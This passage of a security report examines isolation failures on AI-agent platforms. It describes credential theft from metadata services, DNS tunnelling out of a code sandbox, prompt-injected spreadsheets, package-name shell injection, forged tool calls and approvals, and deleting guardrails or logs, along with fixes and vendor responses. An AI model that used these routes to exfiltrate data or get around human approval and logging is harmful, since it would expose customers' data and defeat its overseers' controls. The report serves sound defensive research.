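  "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-east-1:111122223333:memory/*"
}
```

The scoped version names one store:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": [
    "bedrock-agentcore:CreateEvent",
    "bedrock-agentcore:ListEvents",
    "bedrock-agentcore:RetrieveMemoryRecords"
  ],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-east-1:111122223333:memory/support_agent_mem-EXAMPLE"
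}
```

The support agent works equally well with either policy. With the second policy, AWS refuses a request for the finance agent's memory even if the attacker has the right identifier, unless another policy allows it.

The scoped statement doesn't separate the support agent's customers from one another, so an attacker who controls the agent can still read every conversation in its store. If the support agent is allowed to invoke the finance agent, the statement doesn't protect the finance agent's memory either, because the attacker can ask the finance agent what is stored there. The support agent doesn't need to invoke other agents, so its role should not include that permission.

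An asterisk is not always a mistake, because some AWS actions, such as requesting the sign-in token for the image registry, cannot be limited to one resource. Searching for asterisks is a good way to start a review, but somebody has to check what each one covers.

### Whether a broad default is a security flaw

AWS responded similarly to all three research teams. It told Sonrai Security that reading credentials from inside an interpreter was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for configuring the roles. It told Unit 42 that the toolkit's roles have a "flat permission structure" and that nobody should use them in production. After AgentCorruption, a spokesperson called the findings "expected and documented behavior", according to Cornelißen. Eswar adds that AWS pointed to its advice to give a role only the permissions its job requires (least privilege) and stressed that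 access to another account needs explicit authorisation.

None of these attacks broke out of a microVM or crossed into an account that had not granted access. AWS enforced the policies exactly as written, and programs in its cloud commonly get their credentials from a metadata service. If the agent's role had been narrow, the same chat message would have compromised only one agent.

The claim that AWS had documented the behaviour is weaker, because some of the documentation came after the complaints. Unit 42 reports that AWS added the warning about development and testing to the toolkit's page after Unit 42's disclosure. Sonrai Security says the same of AWS's page on credentials management. Customers who deployed agents before these additions could not have read the warnings, and later customers could still miss them because the toolkit created the role without requiring them to read anything.

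The toolkit's role allowed access to other agents by default, which also went against AWS's own security advice. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* that AWS and the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, regard instructions to a model as suggestions and denying access by default as the actual control.

The toolkit could have given the role narrower permissions by default. It creates the agent's repository and memory store, so it could have named those two resources in the role without input from the customer. It could not name in advance the other agents and interpreters a customer would want to use, but it could have left those permissions out until the customer requested them. A beginner's first deployment does have to work, and narrow permissions often cause errors that newcomers cannot diagnose. Some would give up or grant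 full access in frustration. But AWS later removed the permission to invoke other agents, which suggests that a working default did not depend on it.

The researchers argue that defaults matter because people deploy them. This is plausible, since a busy developer has no reason to revisit a role that works, but the experiments did not observe what customers do. Testing the claim would require counting how many production agents still have the role that the toolkit gave them. Unit 42 does not give this count, and neither do Eswar, Spcnet.it or Cornelißen in their accounts of AgentCorruption.

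Even so, the researchers have the stronger argument about the default. AWS showed who has to fix a role once it is in a customer's account, but not why a tool for deploying one agent should have given that agent access to all the others. A narrower default seems to have had few drawbacks.

Like the toolkit's role, AWS's ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore grants broad permissions. BeyondTrust points out that the policy includes the right to run shell commands inside agents' sessions, and a developer might attach it to an agent's role just to get past an error. Torkura reports that AWS users should now move from the starter toolkit to a newer command-line tool, but companies will still have agents they deployed with the old one.

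In December 2026, AWS previewed separate identities for individual agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). Separate identities would make it easier to see which agent did what. Their effect on attacks like these will depend on the permissions each identity starts with.

### How far the results apply to other accounts

A boundary claim states that an agent cannot do something, so one successful attack disproves it for the configuration attacked. Unit 42 needed to download only one image to show that the toolkit's role does not isolate agents' code from each other. The result applies to any account that has the same role and no policy blocking the request, but not to a company that wrote its own roles. A failed attack on that company's agents would not prove them safe, since a different attack might work.

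An attacker might need only "a single prompt", but that doesn't show how often the attack would succeed. Zenity's researchers built the agent they attacked and chose its tools. A company's support agent may have no tool for web requests, or its model may refuse to send credentials to a stranger's server. Cornelißen doesn't report the success rate or the number of attempts. Estimating the likelihood of a break-in requires those numbers, but they matter less for checking a boundary claim, which has to hold even when the attacker already controls the agent.

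The researchers also built the targets they attacked, and a laboratory account can't show which defenses or weaknesses a given company has. A real company may have explicit denies, a separate account for finance or an alarm that would interrupt the attack halfway. It may also have dozens of forgotten agents, old interpreters and keys to outside services that would make the attack worse.

The researchers' employers also benefit from alarming results. Unit 42 ends its article by recommending Palo Alto Networks products that find agents with too many permissions. Zenity (2025) announced a security product for AgentCore on 2 December 2025, 23 days before its researchers sent AWS their first report. These commercial interests may influence which platforms the companies study and how they describe their findings. "God Mode" is marketing language, and Zenity's post describes a single prompt that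 "collapsed the entire cloud security model", although the boundary between accounts held.

The technical findings are more trustworthy than the labels. Anyone with an AWS account could have created the default role and read its permissions. Mitigant, another security company, has since repeated the cross-agent attack with the toolkit's wildcard role. Most importantly, AWS, which had a strong reason to correct a false claim, disputed whether the behaviour was a flaw but did not deny that it occurred.

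Spcnet.it reports no known use of AgentCorruption by real attackers. It also found no CVE (the public reference number that vulnerabilities usually receive) for it, although separate flaws in the toolkit's software have CVEs. A scanner that only checks for CVEs would therefore not flag a role with the old permissions. The lack of known attacks is only mildly reassuring, because AWS's default audit log would miss several steps of such an attack.

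## Controlled attacks on sandboxes, networks and credentials

The finance agent's code interpreter can read the billing files, so an attacker who gets code into it can read them too. The company may still hope that the interpreter is isolated and that the files can't go anywhere. That depends on what "isolated" means, because people use the word for at least three properties of a machine that runs untrusted code:

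- code in the machine cannot escape from it and touch other customers' work
- code in the machine cannot send data to the outside world
- the machine holds no credentials that an attacker could use

A sandbox can hold while network and credential controls fail. BeyondTrust, Unit 42 and Sonrai Security ran hostile code in AgentCore's interpreters, and none reports escaping from a microVM. BeyondTrust (2026) praises the microVM isolation and considers it more solid than what other agent platform vendors provide. However, the researchers did find credentials inside the microVM and ways out over the network.

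### The interpreter's three network modes

A customer who creates an interpreter chooses one of three network modes. In public mode, its code can contact any address on the internet. In sandbox mode, it can contact only S3, AWS's storage service. In VPC (virtual private cloud) mode, the interpreter joins a private network that the customer controls, where it can reach whatever the network's routes and firewall rules allow.

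Sandbox mode needs almost no setup, so it is the obvious choice for a company whose finance agent works on files in one bucket. AWS used to describe it as "complete isolation with no external access". A company that believed this might well give a sandboxed interpreter a stronger role than one with internet access. *Cracks in the Bedrock*, Unit 42's study of the sandbox (Hadad, 2026), says that customers often do this, but gives no figures.

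### Why a name lookup is a way out

Computers find each other by numerical address, and the domain name system (DNS) translates names into addresses. A program that needs a website's address sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks up the address. If the resolver doesn't already have it, it queries other servers until it reaches a name server that the domain's owner controls. Anyone can buy a domain and run its name server.

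The owner can therefore see which names people look up in the domain, and a program can put data into a name. Suppose code in the sandbox looks up a name that begins with a customer's account number and ends with the attacker's domain. The resolver sends the query to the attacker's name server, so the attacker can read the account number in the server's log even though the code never connects to that server. The answer can carry data too, so the attacker can also send instructions into the sandbox this way. This is called DNS tunnelling.

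Blocking connections doesn't close the channel, because the DNS lookup comes before any connection. The channel is slow, though, because each part of a domain name holds at most 63 characters, and BeyondTrust's encoding fitted about 45 bytes of data into each lookup. At that rate, a ten-megabyte file takes more than 200,000 lookups, which an alarm for unusual volumes should catch, but a set of temporary credentials takes only a few dozen.

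### What left the sandbox

BeyondTrust's researchers ran code in an interpreter in sandbox mode to try to contact a server they controlled. The connection failed, as it should have, but the name lookup still reached their server. They reported this to AWS on 1 September 2025, and AWS reproduced it three days later. AWS asked for a fuller demonstration, so the researchers built a two-way channel out of name lookups and their answers and used it to run commands in the sandbox from outside.

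BeyondTrust's demonstration began with a spreadsheet containing hidden instructions. When a user asks an agent to analyse the file, the model may write code that follows those instructions. Once that code was running, the researchers listed the storage buckets that the interpreter's role could read and copied out invented customer records, keys and revenue figures. BeyondTrust doesn't report how often a model would obey such a file, but hostile code can also get in by other routes. For example, the interpreter comes with more than 270 third-party packages, and an attacker who compromised one could run code whenever an agent used that package.

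Unit 42 reported the same path to AWS on 17 November 2025, four months before BeyondTrust published. Its researchers first noticed that the metadata service in the interpreter's machine listed a signed link for uploading logs to a storage bucket, which suggested that the machine had some connection to the outside. They looked up an AWS name as a control, then an unrelated public website. Both lookups succeeded, although the sandbox blocked direct traffic to the website. Finally, they put a made-up secret into a lookup for a domain of their own. The secret appeared at once in their name server's log, in a query from an address belonging to Amazon.

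The signed link mattered less. According to Unit 42, it lets code in the machine write to one fixed location in a bucket that AWS owns, and AWS confirmed that its own logging uses the link. An error message from the bucket also revealed the number of an internal AWS account, but Unit 42 does not report getting into that account.

### AWS changes the description, then the sandbox

AWS put a fix into production on 1 November 2025 but told BeyondTrust on 17 November that it had withdrawn the fix "due to other factors". On 23 December AWS decided to change the documentation instead of fixing the problem. A week later it rated the problem 7.5 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for vulnerability severity, where 7 and above counts as high. The score in BeyondTrust's first report was 8.1.

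| Period | How AWS described sandbox mode | What code in the sandbox could do |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | "complete isolation with no external access" | Use S3; look up any name |
| By March 2026 | Limited external access, including S3 and DNS resolution | Use S3; look up any name |
| By May 2026 | Limited access to AWS services, including S3 | Use S3; look up AWS names |

The last wording comes from AWS's *Resource management*, which no longer mentions DNS. In the meantime, AWS had changed the sandbox to block lookups of outside names. It did so on 15 April 2026, 30 days after BeyondTrust published its findings and 226 days after BeyondTrust first reported them.

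Older accounts are now misleading because AWS has since fixed the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* correctly reported in March that AWS had changed its documentation instead of issuing a patch. BeyondTrust added a note about the fix to the top of its own article but left in statements further down that AWS had decided against one.

AWS said in a public statement, which BeyondTrust reprints, that the sandbox was "operating as expected" and that S3 operations need DNS. This is only partly convincing, because S3 operations need lookups only of S3's own names, and S3 still works in the sandbox now that AWS has blocked the rest. The withdrawn fix suggests that the change was harder to make than it looks from outside. But customers who chose the sandbox for its "complete isolation" did not get what AWS had described, whether or not AWS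 intended the behaviour.

### Storage as a remaining way out

All AWS customers use the same S3 service, and an attacker can own a bucket too. In Sonrai Security's *Global S3*, a researcher found that code in a sandboxed interpreter could read from and write to a bucket in a different organisation. The interpreter didn't need an execution role, because the owner of the outside bucket can grant the access. The researcher then controlled a sandboxed interpreter through such a bucket, much as BeyondTrust had done through name lookups. A bucket is a much more convenient channel for stealing data than name lookups because it accepts whole files.

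Sonrai Security does not consider this a vulnerability. AWS can't know which buckets a customer's code needs, and adding restrictions now could break working systems. AWS's current description of the sandbox is accurate on this point, but a customer could easily take "access Amazon S3" to mean only its own buckets.

Sonrai Security instead recommends a private network with an S3 endpoint (the network's private connection to the storage service) whose policy lists the permitted buckets. For the finance agent's interpreter, the policy would list only the billing bucket.

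### The same probes in every mode

AWS, too, had recommended a private network to customers who wanted complete isolation. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (Gebala, 2026) reports a test of that advice on 26 April 2026. Gebala, who maintains an open-source scanner for AWS accounts, created an interpreter in each mode and ran the same kinds of probe in all of them. The probes looked up AWS and outside names, tried to connect to them, called an AWS service and queried the metadata service. The work took six hours and cost eight cents.

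| Network mode | Looks up outside names | Connects to outside servers | Connects to AWS services | Gebala's verdict for untrusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unsuitable |
| Sandbox | No | No | S3 only | Suitable in many cases |
| Private network, no DNS firewall | Yes | No | Only through the network's private endpoints | Unsuitable |
| Private network with DNS firewall | No | No | Only through the network's private endpoints | Suitable |

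The private network had no route to the internet, and connections to outside servers timed out, yet the interpreter could still look up an outside name. By default, a private network on AWS uses AWS's own resolver, which will look up any name even without a route to the internet. A company that moved its interpreter from the sandbox to a private network in late April, following the advice from AWS and the researchers, could have reopened the channel that AWS had just closed.

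The remedy is a DNS firewall, an AWS service that filters lookups. Gebala added one that allowed AWS names and blocked all others, then reran the probes with nothing else changed. The outside lookup failed, while AWS names still worked. Basic filtering costs $0.60 per million lookups, and rules that try to detect tunnelling cost $0.16 an hour for each network, or about $115 a month. AWS had mentioned the firewall in its response to Unit 42, but a reader who remembered only the advice to use a private network would have missed it.

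The private network in this test had no S3 endpoint, so the interpreter couldn't reach S3. The finance agent's interpreter needs an S3 endpoint for the billing files, so its DNS firewall must let S3's domain names through. Its network would therefore need Sonrai Security's restriction on buckets as well as the firewall.

These results come from one account in one region on one day. Gebala also didn't run a name server to receive data, so the private-network test shows that outside lookups worked but not that any data arrived. BeyondTrust and Unit 42 had demonstrated data arriving from the sandbox, and there is no obvious reason this would fail from a private network.

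Gebala's account of the history is less reliable than the measurements. Gebala assumes that AWS had tightened the sandbox before Unit 42 published on 7 April, but BeyondTrust dates the fix to 15 April. Gebala also suggests that Unit 42 may have described public mode under an older name. However, Unit 42 found that direct traffic was blocked, which does not happen in public mode.

In the same test, the first three runs in the private network timed out because a missing firewall rule kept the interpreter from reaching AWS's own endpoints. A tester who stopped there might have mistaken a broken interpreter for a perfectly isolated one.

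AWS's compliance check for network modes, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, fails any customer-created interpreter in public or sandbox mode, although AWS has publicly called the sandbox ideal for production work that relies on S3 data. Because the check covers only the mode, it would fail the sandbox Gebala tested, which blocked the outside lookup, and pass the private network without a firewall, which allowed it. The check is a good way to find forgotten interpreters in public mode, but the company has to check DNS and S3 access separately.

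### How credentials get into the machine, and out

In every network mode, the metadata service supplies the role's credentials to any code in the interpreter's machine, as it does for agents. In 2025, a Sonrai Security researcher noticed that sandboxed code reached S3 through ordinary signed requests, so the machine had to contain credentials. AWS rejected submitted code if it contained either of two strings associated with the metadata service, but a program can express the same request in many ways, and such a filter catches only some of them. The researcher got past the filter, read the role's credentials and used them on a computer outside AWS's sandbox to access a service that code inside the sandbox couldn't contact.

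The credentials were in the interpreter's output, which goes back to whoever submitted the code, so the attack needed no hidden channel. An agent that shows users what its code printed can leak credentials in its reply in the same way, even if the company has closed every network path from the interpreter.

Sandbox mode limits where the code can connect, but an attacker can use stolen credentials from anywhere, as in AgentCorruption. Creating the interpreter without a role removes the credentials but not the network paths, so in public mode any files that an agent gives the interpreter could still be sent out over the internet.

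### What a session token stops

Unit 42 also found that a program could get the role's credentials from the metadata service with a single plain request, like the one a browser sends to fetch a page. This is dangerous in any program that fetches addresses supplied by its users, for example to preview a link. In an attack called server-side request forgery, a user supplies the metadata service's internal address, which the program can reach but the user can't. The program then fetches the credentials and may display them.

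A stricter version of the service requires a program to first obtain a session token through a different type of request, then attach that token to its request for the credentials. In a simple forgery, the attacker controls only the address the link previewer requests. The previewer always sends a plain request with no token, so the service rejects it. Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime* rates an agent without this requirement as a medium risk.

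On 14 February 2026 AWS made the token compulsory for all newly deployed agents. For agents deployed before then, the customer has to turn the requirement on, using a yes-or-no setting in AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration*. According to Unit 42, new interpreters and managed browsers require the token if the account had never used AgentCore's microVMs before that date, but in accounts that had, they accept requests with or without it. Gebala's sandbox refused a request without a token, as it would in an account new to AgentCore.

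The token does not stop code running inside the machine from obtaining credentials, because that code can complete both steps as easily as the agent's own program. BeyondTrust obtained credentials this way from agents' machines, from interpreters and from AgentCore's managed browser. Standard browser security rules prevent a web page from requesting a token, but whoever controls the browser remotely can alter its requests before it sends them, as the researchers did. An agent's web-request tool might also be enough to obtain credentials if the model can choose the type of request and what to attach to it.

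The requirement is still worth turning on because it takes little effort and makes a common programming mistake much less harmful. It shouldn't count as evidence that a boundary holds, though, because an attacker who controls the agent may be able to run code on its machine.

A company can also watch for attempts by setting alerts on commands that mention the metadata service, as BeyondTrust suggests. An alert that searches for particular text has the same weakness as the filter that Sonrai Security got past. AWS automatically records the text of shell commands that callers run in an agent's machine, but it records code sent to an interpreter only if the customer has set up log delivery. The interpreter's log includes results as well as code, so after a successful attack it may contain the stolen credentials, and the company should restrict who can read it. For the managed browser, AWS offers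 no log of what happened during the session.

### Package names that became commands

The attacks on the interpreter described so far assume the attacker can already run code in it. In September 2026, BeyondTrust described two flaws that let people run code there when they should only have been able to name a software package.

The flaws were in AgentCore's Python software kit, which developers build into their agents. One of its functions installs extra packages in an interpreter session. Smith (2026), in *A Package Name Was All It Took*, explains that the function checked the package name, inserted it into a command and sent the command to the interpreter to run. A shell, the program that runs such commands, treats certain characters as instructions, so a package name containing the right ones could add a second command chosen by the attacker.

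The function originally checked names against an incomplete list of five forbidden characters. AWS replaced the list with a pattern for valid names, but the BeyondTrust researcher Sergio Garcia then found that part of the pattern accepted almost anything. In the second fix, AWS tightened the pattern and made the function mark each name as plain text, so the shell no longer interprets it. Marking names as plain text deals with the cause, whereas the earlier checks depended on someone anticipating every dangerous name.

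| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | AWS bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-12530 | 1.1.3 to 1.6.0 | 1.6.1, April 2026 | 17 June 2026 |
| CVE-2026-16796 | All before 1.18.1 | 1.18.1, July 2026 | 23 July 2026 |

AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) lists the first flaw as fixed in version 1.6.1, but recommends upgrading to the latest version. A company that upgraded only to 1.6.1 still had the second flaw. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) lists every version before 1.18.1 as affected, so the test should check for 1.18.1 or later, including in any copies of the code that the company has modified.

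AWS rated the severity of both flaws 7.3 under CVSS 3.1 and 8.4 under CVSS 4.0. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* that an attacker could steal credentials only if they could influence the input to the installation function, the agent used a vulnerable version, and the interpreter had an execution role. The hostile input could come from a user, from content the agent was processing, or from the list of required packages in someone else's code. The attack did not break the microVM's isolation.

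For companies that can't upgrade, AWS recommends keeping untrusted and model-generated text out of the function. The safest way to do this is to choose packages from a fixed, approved list. That is good practice even after upgrading, because a package with a valid name can still contain hostile code.

The flaws matter less if strangers can already influence the code that the model writes, because an attacker can then ask for hostile code directly and has little need for a trick with package names. They were more serious for a developer who ran only fixed, reviewed code in the interpreter but let users choose the packages, thinking that this was harmless. Anyone who could supply a package name could then use the interpreter's role, and reading the account's policies would not have revealed this.

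## Whether the same failures appear on other clouds and in agent frameworks

Researchers have found ways to use one permission to reach many agents on both Google's and Microsoft's agent platforms, though the causes differ. They have also tested several frameworks, the software kits that developers use to build agents. These tests help show whether AgentCore's problems come from decisions that other providers avoided.

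### Editing one Google chatbot to control the others

Dialogflow CX is Google Cloud's platform for customer-service chatbots. A developer writes a playbook describing how a chatbot should handle a conversation, and can add short Python programs called Code Blocks. A customer's chatbots belong to a project, roughly the equivalent of an AWS account.

*Rogue Agent* (2026), from the data-security company Varonis, shows how permission to edit one chatbot's playbooks could lead to control of every chatbot in the project that used Code Blocks. Google ran all of these Code Blocks in the same managed environment, and any of them could overwrite the file containing the program that ran them. The researchers wrote a Code Block that replaced this file with their own version, which then handled messages to the other chatbots too. It could copy out conversations and make a chatbot give any reply the researchers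 chose, such as a request to sign in again.

This attack required permission to update a playbook, so a member of the public couldn't have started it from the chat window. A dishonest developer could have, or someone with a developer's stolen credentials. Google lets customers grant that permission for a single chatbot, and those who did were following the usual advice to keep permissions narrow. Narrower roles would have contained AgentCorruption, but they made no difference here because the chatbots were connected through a shared environment. That connection didn't appear in any policy, and customers couldn't change it.

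The researchers could then restore the original Code Block, so the chatbot's settings looked normal while the altered file kept running. Google's logs recorded neither the overwriting nor the added code. Varonis doesn't say how long the altered file would have lasted before Google replaced the environment.

The environment also had unrestricted internet access, even when the customer had protected the chatbot with VPC Service Controls, a Google feature meant to keep data inside a perimeter. Its metadata service supplied credentials too, but they belonged to a Google identity with few permissions.

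Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June, and Varonis knows of no real attack before then. Customers didn't have to install anything, but The Hacker News (2026) advises them to check who holds the playbook permission and to search their logs for unexpected updates. The permission check is worthwhile even after the fix, because anyone with the permission can still run code by design.

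Another researcher found a missing permission check in Dialogflow CX's playbook import feature. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-48647 · Google Cloud · Dialogflow Cx* (2026), a user with certain roles could have exploited the flaw to take over a whole project. Google patched it on 15 March 2026.

### The identity that Google's agents share

Google's Vertex AI platform includes Agent Engine, a service for agents that developers write in code. By default, these agents share an identity that Google manages.

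In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026), from the security company XM Cyber, tested what someone could do with permission to update one of these agents. They hid hostile code in a currency-conversion tool, updated the agent and asked it a question that triggered the tool. The code obtained the shared identity's credentials from the metadata service. With those credentials, an attacker could read every chat session and agent memory in the project, and the files in its storage buckets. The permissions they list also cover changing memories, so memory poisoning looks possible, but they don't report trying it.

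In *Double Agents*, Unit 42 obtained the same identity's credentials by deploying an agent with a tool written to reveal them. With these credentials, Unit 42 could read all the project's buckets and download restricted images from Google's repositories. Google told the researchers that other controls prevent this identity from altering the images, so an attacker couldn't have used it to infect other customers' agents.

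Both teams wrote the hostile code themselves, so their results show what the credentials allow, but not that a stranger could extract those credentials from an ordinary agent by chatting with it. The results are still enough to test a boundary claim. If the example company moved its support and finance agents to Agent Engine with the default identity that XM Cyber tested, the claim that the support agent cannot read the finance agent's memory would be false, even though nobody there had written a wildcard permission.

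Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the service was "working as intended". After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation and recommended that customers supply their own service account with only the permissions an agent needs. AWS had given customers much the same advice about roles. This remedy works only if each agent has its own service account, because agents that share a custom one can still use each other's permissions.

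Shparaga and Hasson found an even less obvious route in Ray on Vertex AI, which runs large computing jobs on groups of machines. An administrator who judged the read-only Viewer role by its name would have had little reason to refuse it, but someone with that role could open a command window with full control of the main machine. The credentials there could read and write data in storage buckets and in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

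### One credential for many agents at Microsoft

Microsoft's agents get their identities from Entra, the company's directory of users and programs. An administrator creates agent identities from a blueprint, a template that also holds the credential for signing in. Microsoft Foundry and Copilot Studio, two Microsoft products for building agents, use these identities.

Datadog Security Labs' three-post series *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that an agent identity has no credential of its own. The service that runs the agent presents the blueprint's credential and exchanges the resulting token for one that belongs to the agent. Anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can therefore act as every agent made from it. That can be 250 agents in each tenant (an organisation's own Entra directory), and several tenants can use the same blueprint.

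In the second post, Datadog Security Labs demonstrated the attack on two tenants, a parent company's and a subsidiary's. The researchers started with an account in the parent's tenant that held the Agent ID Administrator role, and added a credential to a blueprint there. The subsidiary had used that blueprint to create an agent that issued temporary passcodes to locked-out staff. Without needing to send the agent's model a message, the researchers signed in as the agent, issued a passcode for the subsidiary's top administrator and took over the subsidiary's tenant.

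This is the strongest published case against Microsoft's agent identities, but it requires the attacker to already hold a powerful role. Datadog Security Labs also acknowledges that ordinary applications carry the same risk, though with fewer identities behind each credential. The damage may be smaller for Foundry agents, because Microsoft gives every published agent its own identity and blueprint, so taking over one blueprint would expose one agent. An attacker with the administrator role could still take over the blueprints one by one.

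Until April 2026, the same role also gave its holder a way to take over application identities that had nothing to do with agents. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, from the identity-security company Silverfort, describes how the holder could become the owner of such an identity, add a credential and sign in as the application. Silverfort suspects that this was possible because Microsoft built agent identities from the same directory objects as application identities, so a permission meant for agents also applied to applications. Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft had fixed it everywhere by 9 April. About 99% of the customer tenants that Silverfort examined had at least one application identity worth taking over, but few had assigned the role to anyone.

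Microsoft blocks agents from holding some powerful directory roles, including Global Administrator. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports finding no such restriction on Azure's roles, which govern cloud resources, and an agent can even be an Owner. A hurried developer can therefore give an agent far too much access on Azure, just as on AWS.

The third Datadog Security Labs post recommends limiting who holds roles that allow a blueprint takeover, and reviewing what agents built from other organisations' blueprints can do.

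### CoreBreak: tools that ran without the model

An agent's program should run a tool only after the model has called it. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi showed that components from Amazon, Google and the web-development company Vercel could run a tool the model had not called. They named the findings CoreBreak. According to trackr.live's *CoreBreak*, none of the components reliably checked that a tool call had come from the model.

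The Amazon component was AgentCore's harness, a service in which AWS runs the agent's program for the customer. If the last message in a request contained a tool call, the harness ran the call immediately, even though the caller had written it. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), the caller had to be signed in and could use only the tools the customer had configured on that harness.

Google's flaw was in its Agent Development Kit (ADK) for Python, which lets developers require a person's approval before certain tools run. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-18236*, when an approval came back, the kit did not check whether the tool belonged to the agent, whether it needed approval, or whether its inputs matched the original call. An attacker who could insert events into the session's history could forge an approval or change what a genuine one applied to. For example, a finance employee might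 approve a $20 refund, and the agent might then pay $20,000.

Vercel's flaw affected two packages that let coding agents in a sandbox use tools outside it. The packages identified an authorised program by the text of the command that started it, and hostile code in the sandbox could imitate that text.

The model took no part in the decision and never received the request, so it could not refuse, and filters on its input and output had nothing to examine. In an earlier study of cooperating agents on Amazon Bedrock, by contrast, Unit 42 attacked through the model, and Bedrock's built-in filter for prompt attacks stopped every attack Unit 42 had demonstrated.

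AWS had changed its service by 31 July, which protected users of the AgentCore harness automatically. Developers using Google's kit had to upgrade to version 2.5.0, released on 16 July. Vercel's users needed version 1.0.29 of its Codex package or 1.0.28 of its OpenCode package, both released on 10 July. trackr.live found no public evidence of real attacks using any of these flaws.

Developers who use the Strands kit for Python, or run their own agent program on AgentCore, have to add the check themselves. In early August, Strands still ran a tool call it found in the last message, so that a paused agent could resume its work. According to its documentation, an agent treats its message history as trusted input. That is safe if only the kit writes the history, but a web server that forwards whatever a visitor sends could let the visitor choose a tool and its inputs.

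The simplest protection is to accept only plain text from visitors and reject everything else. A program that instead deletes a suspicious last message must then check the message before it, which may also contain a tool call. Forged tool results need the same treatment because, although they can't start a tool directly, they can give the model false information about what a tool returned.

A well-made boundary claim already assumes that the model offers no protection, so the AWS flaw does not falsify it. If the support agent's role and tools allow only order lookups, an attacker who bypasses the model can still only look up orders. The Google flaw is more worrying here because human approval is a check outside the model, and a company could reasonably have counted it as part of the boundary.

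### Eight routes through Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's wider platform for AI applications, has an agent service separate from AgentCore. In an article for The Hacker News (2026), Eli Shparaga of XM Cyber describes eight ways to attack applications on Bedrock. Each starts with an attacker who has permission over something the model or agent depends on.

| What the permission controls | Target | Permission | What an attacker could do |
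|---|---|---|---|
| Company data | Source files of a knowledge base, a document collection that agents search | `s3:GetObject` | Read the files without using the model |
| Company data | The knowledge base's searchable index | `bedrock:GetKnowledgeBase`, plus access to stored credentials | Take control of the index |
| Agent behaviour | The agent itself | `bedrock:UpdateAgent` or `bedrock:CreateAgent` | Rewrite its instructions; with a further permission, add a hostile tool |
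| Agent behaviour | A flow, which sets the steps of a task | `bedrock:UpdateFlow` | Copy data elsewhere or remove an authorisation step |
| Agent behaviour | A shared prompt template | `bedrock:UpdatePrompt` | Change the instructions of every agent that uses it |
| Tool code | The function behind a tool | `lambda:UpdateFunctionCode` or `lambda:PublishLayer` | Run hostile code whenever the agent uses the tool |
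| Safeguards | A guardrail, which filters input and output | `bedrock:UpdateGuardrail` or `bedrock:DeleteGuardrail` | Weaken or remove the filter |
| Records | Logs of model use | `bedrock:PutModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration`, or permission to delete logs | Redirect future logs or erase old ones |

Shparaga calls these paths validated, but the article doesn't describe the tests. Some need little proof, since anyone allowed to delete a guardrail can remove its protection. The list is most useful for finding resources that agents share. If the support and finance agents use the same prompt template, whoever can edit it can write instructions for both, even without permission to edit either agent.

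A support agent doesn't need permission to update agents, flows, prompts or guardrails, so any of these permissions in its role is a clear sign of a mistake. A company can also set alerts for when any of them is used. Changing a prompt doesn't require redeploying the application, so ordinary application monitoring may miss the change, but it should appear in AWS's audit log as a management event.

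### What the platforms have in common

| Platform | Shared component | Permission or access needed | Resulting reach | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore, old default role | Wildcard permissions in each agent's role | Control of one agent | Other agents in the account and region | Narrower default; customers must review old roles |
| Google Dialogflow CX | Environment that runs Code Blocks | Update one chatbot's playbooks | All chatbots in the project that use Code Blocks | Google, June 2026 |
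| Google Vertex AI Agent Engine | Default service identity | Update one agent | Sessions, memories and storage files in the project | Customer supplies a separate identity for each agent |
| Microsoft Entra agent identities | Blueprint credential | Add a credential to the blueprint | All agents made from it, in every tenant | Customer restricts administrator roles |
| AgentCore harness (CoreBreak) | Program that runs the tools | Call the harness | Tools configured on that harness | AWS, July 2026 |
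| Google ADK (CoreBreak) | Session history | Insert events into the history | Tools the agent's program can run | Customer upgrades |
| Vercel packages (CoreBreak) | Link between sandbox and outside tools | Run code in the sandbox | Outside tools offered to that session | Customer upgrades |
| Amazon Bedrock | Prompts, tool code and knowledge bases | Edit or read the shared item | Agents and data that depend on it | Customer narrows permissions |

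Some of these similarities are structural, so the same weaknesses will probably appear on agent platforms that nobody has tested yet. An agent that uses cloud resources needs credentials where its code runs, so hostile code in the same place can often use them too. Anyone who can edit an agent's code can use its permissions, whatever the provider calls the right to edit. Letting agents share an identity or an environment also leaves customers with less to set up, so providers have the same reason to allow it.

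Other similarities are coincidental. Google and Microsoft each made a mistake that widened an attacker's reach, but Google left an important file open to overwriting, while Microsoft applied an ownership permission to too many kinds of object.

The CoreBreak flaws have different causes. AWS and Google both store tool calls in a conversation's history and let a paused agent continue from it, so both had a reason to trust that history. Vercel's flaw, which trackr.live regards as the same failure in a different form, had the same result but came from misidentifying a program by its command line, a mistake programmers were making long before language models existed.

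The number of published findings is weak evidence of which platform is safest. AWS published at least four bulletins on AgentCore flaws between 8 June and 4 August 2026. One of them, *CVE-2026-11393* (2026), describes how text in an existing agent's settings could become code when a developer imported that agent. Microsoft's *Azure AI Foundry M365 published agents Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* gives much less detail. It attributes a flaw to "improper access control" and says that customers don't need to do anything. An outsider can't tell from it whether the affected agents shared a component.

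Much of the evidence also comes from the same few teams. Unit 42 looked for credentials in the metadata service on both AWS and Google, and XM Cyber looked for powerful edit permissions on both, so the two clouds may look more alike than they would if researchers had looked for different weaknesses. A platform may have no published findings because fewer people have examined it.

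## What incidents and surveys show about deployed systems

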